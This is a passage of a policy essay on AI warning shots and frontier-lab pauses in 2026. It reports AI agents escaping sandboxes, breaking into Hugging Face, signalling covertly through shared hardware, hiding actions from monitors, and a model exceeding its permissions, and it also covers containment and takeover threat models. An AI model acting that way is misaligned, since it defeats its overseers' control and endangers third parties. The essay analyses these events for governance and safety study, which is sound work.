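In the same month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 1 it had described the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, as its most aligned model and the one most likely to stay within its instructions. It had tested this with a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Within weeks, GPT-6.1 Astra was failing internal tests because it went beyond what it had permission to do.

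OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) still describes GPT-6.1 Astra as held back until it could meet the company's safety standards. By then, seven weeks after the first reports, the delay had lasted longer than either pause in training. A software patch can't end it, because the problem is the model's behaviour.

### What the companies gained from stopping

OpenAI used the September pause to attack its own research environment, assigning teams of agents that ran on its best hacking models to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from virtual machines that should have contained them, and discovered how isolated agents could signal to one another through shared hardware. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports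 that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying code in February but released a new version only after OpenAI contacted them, which made people who had never used an OpenAI product a little safer too.

The tests also revealed gaps in the August repairs. After the break-in, OpenAI had cut most connections between its training environment and the internet but kept a few for services such as logging. Its agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had therefore probably restarted its largest RL run in an environment that a capable model could have escaped.

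OpenAI now trains its frontier models in what it calls an offline world. The agents still browse and use applications, but the pages are stored copies. The restriction will stay until other safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not explained what that would take.

The offline world is AI's closest equivalent so far to the weakened bacteria that allowed biologists to resume gene splicing in the 1970s. In both cases, researchers went back to risky experiments once they had better containment. Unlike the bacteria, AI models get better at escaping from one year to the next, so OpenAI will have to keep testing the containment against each new model. It has reserved compute for this.

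Even now the container depends on monitoring. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by The Tribune, that its agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This implies that other routes existed and that OpenAI was counting on its monitors to notice anyone using them. On October 22 METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. The findings show that outsiders could find serious problems in a system OpenAI relied on, but not that the September repairs failed, because they came from a trial review earlier in the year.

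The pauses also changed the rules for resuming training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of September 28, argues that a developer should have to document its safety arguments before continuing any frontier RL run. This documentation is modeled on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power. Regulators usually judge safety cases, but at OpenAI an internal advisory group and a committee of the board of the foundation that oversees the company review them.

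### Restraint or repair

These events could be read as a company learning to restrain itself. In June OpenAI's staff knew that agents were probing the company's network and let the test continue. In September they stopped RL on all the most capable models after a much smaller incident, in which one agent exchanged a few questions with a chatbot. OpenAI also gave up one model and withheld another from customers who would have paid for it. Its largest RL run was idle for up to 50 of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1, a significant delay in such a close race. If each incident leads to a stricter response, a worse incident might lead a company to stop for months.

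The pauses can also be seen as repairs. Each pause in training lasted until OpenAI decided it had fixed the weaknesses that worried it. Nobody asked whether the company should be building more capable models at all. Meanwhile, GPT-6 Astra came out, and AI took on more of the research. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used coding agents only modestly in January but was using more than $600 worth of model time a day by mid-August. A short pause for repairs may do little to slow long-term progress, especially if researchers spend it designing better models.

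The evidence favours the second view of the pauses in training. Their length depended on how long repairs took, and the repairs made it possible to move on to stronger models. OpenAI calls the policy "pacing", which implies that development continues. The first view is right that the company became more willing to stop, but so far it has been willing to stop only briefly. That willingness is also hard to separate from self-interest, because a company whose agents are stealing credentials from other firms and from its own servers has good business reasons to find out why before it trains another model.

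The view that restraint is growing would be much more convincing if a company had halted training over a problem it did not know how to fix. The training pauses were responses to network gaps and leaky sandboxes, which are familiar engineering problems. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer, because nobody has a reliable method for keeping a capable model within its instructions. OpenAI responded by withholding the model from the public, and it had resumed frontier training by October 1 with the problem unsolved.

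## Whether a worse accident would stop development

The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and caused no blackouts, and the pauses that followed lasted weeks. A worse accident might lead to a longer stop, perhaps even a general pause. But the response depends on more than the amount of harm. COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, and governments have still done little to stockpile protective equipment or plan vaccine distribution for the next pandemic.

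### What makes a warning shot effective

Some advocates of a halt judge possible warning shots by eight criteria. One is that the event must be likely. Hackers have repeatedly attacked power grids and pipelines, so another such attack is a safe prediction, unlike an AI seizure of nuclear weapons that somebody stops at the last minute. Another criterion is that the event must be timely, meaning that governments can still act afterwards. A severe pandemic could fail this test by overwhelming governments for two years while AI companies carried on working.

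A visceral event is one that people feel in their own lives. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. This alarmed specialists but made little lasting impression on anyone else abroad. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

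Suddenness matters because people get used to gradual change. Drones dropped tear gas on crowds in 2018, and Russian soldiers have since surrendered to robots in Ukraine, but the public never had to decide all at once what it thought about armed machines. The event should also be unexpected, since people rarely change their minds over something they predicted. Films and official reports have described crippling cyberattacks for decades, so an ordinary one would only confirm what most people believe.

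People must then attribute the event to AI. They could act even if they were wrong about the cause, but they are unlikely to act if it stays in dispute, as the origin of COVID-19 has. They must also come to oppose further AI development rather than welcome it. Ukraine presents its ground robots as a way to spare soldiers' lives, and someone who watches them in battle may well want their own army to buy some.

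The last criterion is that a policy response is ready. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mostly in other countries, had caused severe birth defects. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, and a stronger version became law within months.

Few events would meet all eight criteria. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each one independently, it would have about a 17% chance of meeting them all. But the criteria aren't independent (a terrible enough event is visceral and probably unexpected), and an event might succeed without meeting one or two of them, so the true chance of success could be a good deal higher.

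### Pandemics, weapons and attacks on infrastructure

A pandemic started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but AI's role might be hard to prove. The virus might show no sign of having been designed, let alone with a chatbot's help. The AI company could search its records, but it may have kept only the conversations that its software flagged as dangerous, and the software may have missed the relevant ones. The attacker could also have spread the work over several accounts and models, or run an open model on their own computer. And a company that found the evidence might want to hide it.

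Even a proven link to AI might not turn people against it, because researchers would also be using AI to design vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Governments would have good reason to pay for more of both, and AI companies could present themselves as part of the response.

Military uses of AI are less likely to advance suddenly or turn people against the technology. The US military's Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to help find targets, has been in development since 2017 and has about 80,000 users. Image recognition made targeting about ten times faster, and language models made it another five times faster. Much of this work is secret, the changes came in small steps, and the officers who saw them up close mostly wanted more. If AI-written software allowed one drone to beat ten others in a dogfight, the governments that had fallen behind would be the most alarmed.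 They might propose limits, but the leading country would have little reason to accept them.

Armed robots on the streets of a rich democracy would be more shocking, because viewers would see machines threatening people like themselves. Viewers would probably blame the police force that sent the robots and the firm that made them, and few would think of the AI laboratories whose models helped write the software.

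A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, such as water, power or payments, is the most likely of these events. An attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, although nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. Attacks are getting easier to attribute to AI, partly because an agent works faster than any human hacker and partly because AI companies sometimes catch the attackers themselves. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a campaign in which its own Claude Code had carried out most of the hacking. It justified continuing to build such models by arguing that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defence.

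That argument is self-interested but not foolish, because a defender with a good model can find and repair a flaw before a criminal finds it. As long as this seems to work, each attack is a reason to develop better AI for defenders. The argument would stop being persuasive only if attacks kept succeeding after defenders had been using the best models for some time. Even then, if the attacker were a hostile state, people would probably be angry at that state.

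### The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions

Britain soon had a case of this type. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion on November 26, 2026, and took many of its online services down as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed that the attack was deliberate (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). The online platform for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, was back after six days. The state pension and child maintenance platforms took a week (LBC, *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*). Regular payments continued throughout, and the DWP's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* states that there was no evidence of lost customer data.

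On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). The government named no tools or methods, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears as Andy Burnham Calls* (2026) cautions against mistaking the government's assessment for a forensic finding. Speed alone is fairly weak evidence of AI use, because hackers have used fast automated tools for decades.

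The table applies the criteria to this attack and to the break-in at Hugging Face. It leaves out likelihood, since both events happened.

| Criterion | Hugging Face, July 2026 | DWP, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timely | Yes | Yes |
| Visceral | Hardly: stolen code and credentials | Partly: a week without some online services, but payments continued |
| Sudden | Partly: a three-day attack, with the details emerging over weeks | Yes |
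| Unexpected | Yes, especially the agents' cooperation | No |
| Attributed to AI | Yes, by the developer itself | Yes, by the prime minister, on incomplete evidence |
| Hostility to AI development | Some | Some, but also anger at the attackers and at weak defences |
| Response ready | Repairs to OpenAI's systems | Reviews of cyber defences and a bill on resilience |

Officials had predicted something like the DWP attack. Earlier that month the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Richard Horne, had warned that Britain would probably face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. It found that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and differed from ordinary criminals only in being faster, cheaper and more persistent. A minister who reads that will want to fix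 those weaknesses.

Burnham ordered an expert review of the department and a rapid assessment of defences across the government. Others proposed more technology. Louis Mosley of Palantir, a software company with more than £600 million in British public contracts, called the attack a wake-up call and complained that defence still works at "analogue speed", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). Trevor Dearing of the security firm Illumio told ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* that organisations now switch off services to contain attacks and "people will have to get used to that." If people do get used to it, the next attack will shock them less.

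Yet Burnham also used the attack to argue that humans must keep control of AI. He quoted a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute said that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them. He proposed four safeguards, none of them a halt to development, and hopes the G20 countries will adopt them in 2027. The attackers were presumably people using AI as a tool, so the attack had little to do with AI escaping control. Burnham could still connect the two because he and the public were already thinking about control of AI.

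The break-in at Hugging Face was better evidence of that danger because there was no human attacker to blame, but most people had never used the company's services. Pointer (2026) reported in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that bills in Congress were unlikely to advance soon. If a developer's own agents shut down a service that millions of people depend on, that would combine the two events and meet far more of the criteria than either did.

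### Why a superintelligence might give no warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that even such an event would help much. They argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, that a superintelligence that wanted to defeat humanity would be clever enough to wait until it could win, and that any disaster people survive and learn from must therefore come from a much weaker system.

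People may draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. The AI companies respond that the real danger was bad people, so they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies could add that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. Both arguments are for building more capable AI, and both would sound reasonable to a frightened government.

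Yudkowsky and Soares also expect danger to grow unevenly. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as a primate a tenth of the way to becoming human would not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. By August 2025, models had already lied to developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the public had reacted little. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that slightly more serious attempts would not be news either, because people would already have heard similar reports.

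Engineers can learn from a disaster if they understand what failed. After a fire killed three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes to wiring, a leaky coolant line, pure oxygen and flammable materials, and changed its designs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI company, by contrast, can only retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. OpenAI did somewhat better in 2026, when it traced part of its agents' cheating to a particular training run, but it had not managed to make GPT-6.1 Astra stay within its instructions.

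Their prediction of another muted response now looks too pessimistic. The break-in at Hugging Face made news around the world, and OpenAI stopped some of its training. They were more accurate about what people would learn from it, since most of the response went into containing the next model. They also concede that a small disaster could lead to a harsh response. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way, but only if they already had a ban in mind.

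### How smaller shocks could add up

People who expect more from warning shots can accept that a superintelligence would give no warning and still argue that a series of smaller shocks will be enough. Nuclear testing is a good precedent. Pressure for the 1963 test ban treaty built up over nine years, first from alarm about fallout and then from the Cuban missile crisis, so no single event had to persuade everyone.

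Repeated incidents are also harder to excuse. A developer can dismiss one escape as a fluke or a badly designed test, but after the fifth, insurers, customers and the developer's own staff will want to know why it keeps happening. Each incident also leaves investigators, auditors and officials with the job of preventing the next one, and they will have proposals ready when it happens. Small incidents may even get a more careful response than a catastrophe would, since a government that has lost a million citizens is likely to look for an enemy.

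OpenAI's behaviour fits this argument, because the company reacted more strictly to a small escape in September than to the warnings in June. Burnham thought it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

The argument is weakened by the fact that people can also adapt to repeated shocks. Companies and governments repair whatever failed, and a level of disruption that would have been a scandal in 2025 becomes a normal part of using computers. Shocks also take time to accumulate. The nine years before the test ban treaty would be far too long if AI systems are soon improving themselves.

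### What political scientists have learned from disasters

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found that policy changes when three conditions are met at once. People recognise a problem, somebody already has a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable. A disaster can open such a "window", but it soon closes, and there is rarely time to invent a policy before it does. Kingdon also found that a disaster seldom makes an issue prominent unless people already believe something is wrong or similar events have occurred. For example, people might see one plane crash as bad luck but several as a sign of a problem with the system.

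Thomas Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, largely because an organised group of geologists and engineers pressed for it. After hurricanes, Congress mostly talked about relief. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland concluded that awareness turns into policy when the media and much of the public care about the issue, advocacy groups exist, and policy ideas already exist.

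Oil spills are the most useful of his cases for AI. Congress had argued for about fourteen years over who should pay for spills before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, which increased shipowners' liability and required tankers to have double hulls. As Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, the law made transporting oil safer but was not designed to reduce the amount transported.

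But the same spill also helped to block oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. A Senate committee had just approved a bill to allow it, and after the accident the bill stalled. Organised opponents kept the refuge closed until 2017. Drilling there was already illegal, so they only had to prevent a new law from passing. AI companies, by contrast, are already allowed to train more capable models, so people who want a pause must get a law or treaty adopted before the opportunity passes.

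This research gives both views some support. Kingdon's finding about similar events supports the idea that shocks accumulate and counts against waiting for one decisive disaster. Kingdon and Birkland also confirm that the result depends largely on preparation, as Yudkowsky and Soares insist. Most governments' plans for better cyber defences are much further advanced than their plans for a halt. However, Kingdon and Birkland studied American domestic policy, and a general pause would need policy windows to be open in several governments at once.

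### Public support for a pause

Majorities of Americans favoured a pause long before the incidents of 2026. In April 2023, 69% of the 20,810 adults in a survey by YouGov (2023) supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question began by saying that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause, and mentioned no opponents. Support was 58% in a version without that introduction. In the summer of 2025, 67% favoured a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations exist, and 16% opposed it, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven.

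Polls show no clear sign that the break-in at Hugging Face changed many minds about AI. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). An AP-NORC poll in late September put the figure at 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the Pew poll 16% were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, the share choosing "too fast" was 75% in February and 65% in September. That difference may come entirely from how the pollsters asked the question, but neither comparison shows a surge in concern.

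Attitudes to AI had been hardening slowly before the break-in. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults, after improving for two years.

Politicians have probably held back because few people vote on the issue. In a poll that ended on June 1, YouGov (2026) found that only 19% of Americans expected AI to affect their lives a great deal. Support for a pause may also be weaker than polls about a pause suggest. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and people can disagree about whether a temporary pause counts as slowing down or stopping.

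Fear of losing to China may be less of an obstacle with voters than with governments. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports that 81% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll thought it very important to keep AI under human control, while 45% were concerned about losing the technological race to other countries. Since a majority already favours restraint, a worse accident would have to make those people care enough to punish politicians who ignore them.

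### An event that would test both views

A worse accident on its own would probably lead to tighter security, more auditing and a few more weeks of halted training. It could lead to a general pause if people clearly blamed the development of more capable models and governments had a plan for a pause ready to sign. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the first outcome from almost any accident today, while people who think shocks accumulate would expect a general pause to become more likely with each accident.

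A second break-in by a leading developer's own agents, about as harmful as the one at Hugging Face, would best show whether shocks accumulate or people get used to them. Another attack like the one on the DWP could not settle this, because both sides would expect the government to spend more on defence after an attack by a human. A much worse break-in would be harder to interpret, since people might react more strongly just because of the damage. If shocks accumulate, governments should respond to the second break-in more forcefully than to the first, for instance by prohibiting the training of more capable models until developers can show that they control the ones they have. If the developer patches its network and resumes within weeks, and public attention fades faster than it did in 2026, then people are getting used to the warnings.

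## Companies' attempts to slow down together, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone to pause after their incidents in 2026, and each could expect its rivals to use the time. People inside and outside the companies had been trying since 2023 to get the leading developers to slow down together. By early December 2026, the developers had not agreed on a common limit, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted one.

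### The open letter of March 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter to all AI laboratories. The signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety rules. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly.

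No major developer paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. In December Google announced Gemini and claimed it outperformed GPT-4 on most standard tests.

Even a willing company would have found the request hard to follow. OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so its rivals could not tell exactly where the limit was. Nobody could check what another company was training either.

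Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers would not have known what to do with the extra months, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares using them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for safety research, but companies and governments could also have used the time to work out how to monitor one another's training runs, which they still had no good way of doing in 2026.

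Two months after the letter, OpenAI raised the possibility of a different kind of slowdown in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Developers would agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year, and an international authority would inspect the largest projects. OpenAI did not propose a figure for the limit.

### Pausing after a failed test

In September 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed a more selective pause. Under the scheme that Alaga and Schuett describe in *Coordinated pausing*, developers carry on until one of them finds a model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. The scheme has five steps:

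1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models.
3. The other developers learn about the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
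5. The developers resume work only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would hold back the release of similar models, restrict access to those already on the market and stop publishing related research. A company cannot restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded, so the participants would have to agree not to release the weights of frontier models.

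Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily and the public puts pressure on those that don't. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause. In the third, one auditor tests several companies' models, and its contracts allow it to warn all the companies when one model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

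In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought a developer should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is much harder to say which capabilities are dangerous enough. If the threshold is too low, companies will keep pausing for no good reason, and if it is too high, a dangerous model will pass. Alaga and Schuett leave open where to set the threshold and which models count as "similar".

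The scheme has a clear advantage over the six-month pause, because nobody has to stop before there is evidence of danger. But it also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly, since a company that finds dangerous abilities risks having to stop its own work and angering every rival that has to stop too. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers and giving an outside auditor power to inspect documents and interview staff, which would help.

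OpenAI's concern in August 2026 that Astra might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability was close to the kind of discovery they had in mind. OpenAI delayed some of its training, but no other company was obliged to stop.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic also pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) by how dangerous they were, and each higher level required stronger safeguards. Other developers soon published similar policies, all of them voluntary.

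Anthropic had begun to loosen the policy by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3 protections. Testers thought the model might help novices make biological weapons. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4, including warning tests for it, before any of its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force on the release date described the dangerous abilities only in general terms and left out the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that in October 2024 it had changed how the levels worked.

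In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By Amodei's estimate, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this condition makes a pause unlikely.

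### Why each company races when both would rather slow down

A small example shows why such a pledge is hard to keep. Suppose only two companies, A and B, are building frontier models, and each can slow down or race. The numbers in the table are invented and show how good each outcome is for a company, counting both its profits and the danger of an accident.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
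| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July.

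Now suppose an evaluator that both companies trust can inspect them. Each company promises to go slowly unless the evaluator catches the other racing, and to race if it does. Let *p* be the probability that the evaluator catches cheating early. If A cheats undetected, it gets 4. If the evaluator catches A, both companies race and A gets 1. On average, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the promise is worth 3, so A should keep it if *p* is greater than one third.

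At those payoffs, even a mediocre evaluator is good enough, but the more winning is worth, the better the evaluator has to be. If winning the race alone were worth 10 instead of 4, cheating would be worth 10 − 9*p*, and the evaluator would have to catch more than 78% of cheats. Companies that believe they are close to superintelligence would probably value winning even more.

Even with an evaluator, A does best by racing if it expects B to race regardless, so someone still has to get both companies to make the promise. The agreement can also fail if a third company races, because slowing down together may then be worth less to A and B than racing, however good the evaluator is.

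The example also assumes that each company thinks racing alone is a good outcome for itself. A company that expected racing alone to end in catastrophe would rate it far below 3 and would have no reason to cheat on a partner that had slowed down.

### The employees' letter

In June 2026, Anthropic called for AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, as Scientific American reported. On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the number later reached 1,386.

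The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They made essentially the same argument as the one in the table, but applied it to countries as well as companies.

The signatories had more influence than the people who usually sign such letters. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the companies had to coordinate "to survive". Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, warned that pacing would work only if it was international and that a badly designed system could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies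 to start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved.

Signing the statement did not commit the companies to anything, but it made it harder for any of them to claim that only outsiders were worried.

### Amodei's first essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei went further and called for AI development to slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because AI was helping to build it, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

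Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but said this did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent that time on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In the two-company example, the evaluators provide the check, the agreement between companies is the promise, and the third step deals with rivals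 outside that agreement.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more guarded. He thought the direction was correct but the details needed working through, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Hassabis wanted a standards body for the whole industry, and Musk had suggested that rivals review one another's models before release, as Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Under Musk's plan, the reviewers would have the strongest motive to look for faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them and copy what they saw.

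The evaluators' first results were mixed. METR reported on November 5 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches, a software blog that is highly critical of the company. Mowshowitz thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. The worry is understandable, but a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know that the evaluators can see everything relevant.

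### Competition law

An agreement between companies to slow down might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, advice to companies from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for public safety. AI companies that agreed to slow down would need a better defence than the claim that less competition makes AI safer.

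Existing exemptions would help only a little. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies that do research together, but only partially, according to Holland & Knight. The act fits a joint project on AI safety much better than an agreement to train fewer or smaller models. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the same problem in June about the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested. In his September essay, Amodei asked for a waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

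Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by telling a common auditor about a dangerous model and having the auditor warn the others, as Alaga and Schuett suggest, so that competitors don't have to negotiate directly. A law that required every developer to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal. It would also bind developers that don't want to cooperate, which is one reason Amodei gives for preferring regulation.

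Competition law is a serious obstacle to a joint limit on training, but it doesn't stop a company from acting on its own. In September, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

### What Anthropic did in November

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay listing steps Anthropic had already taken alone. The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei promised to extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general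 release of new frontier models.

Unlike the summer pauses, the delay was not a response to an incident. It was also narrow, because Anthropic could keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning.

Under the second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and says the period may get longer.

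He wants the law to require much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess the risks before they train or use a powerful model internally, as well as before they sell it.
- A government agency or a licensed outside body would test models and could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
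- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- Authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain thresholds without matching safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to control the chain reaction. The wait would give people time to study each new model before it helped build the next one.

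### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are very large, and that he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei also thinks Anthropic does more good by staying in the race. When the company adopts a good practice, people choose to work there because of it, and rivals copy the practice to compete for staff. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

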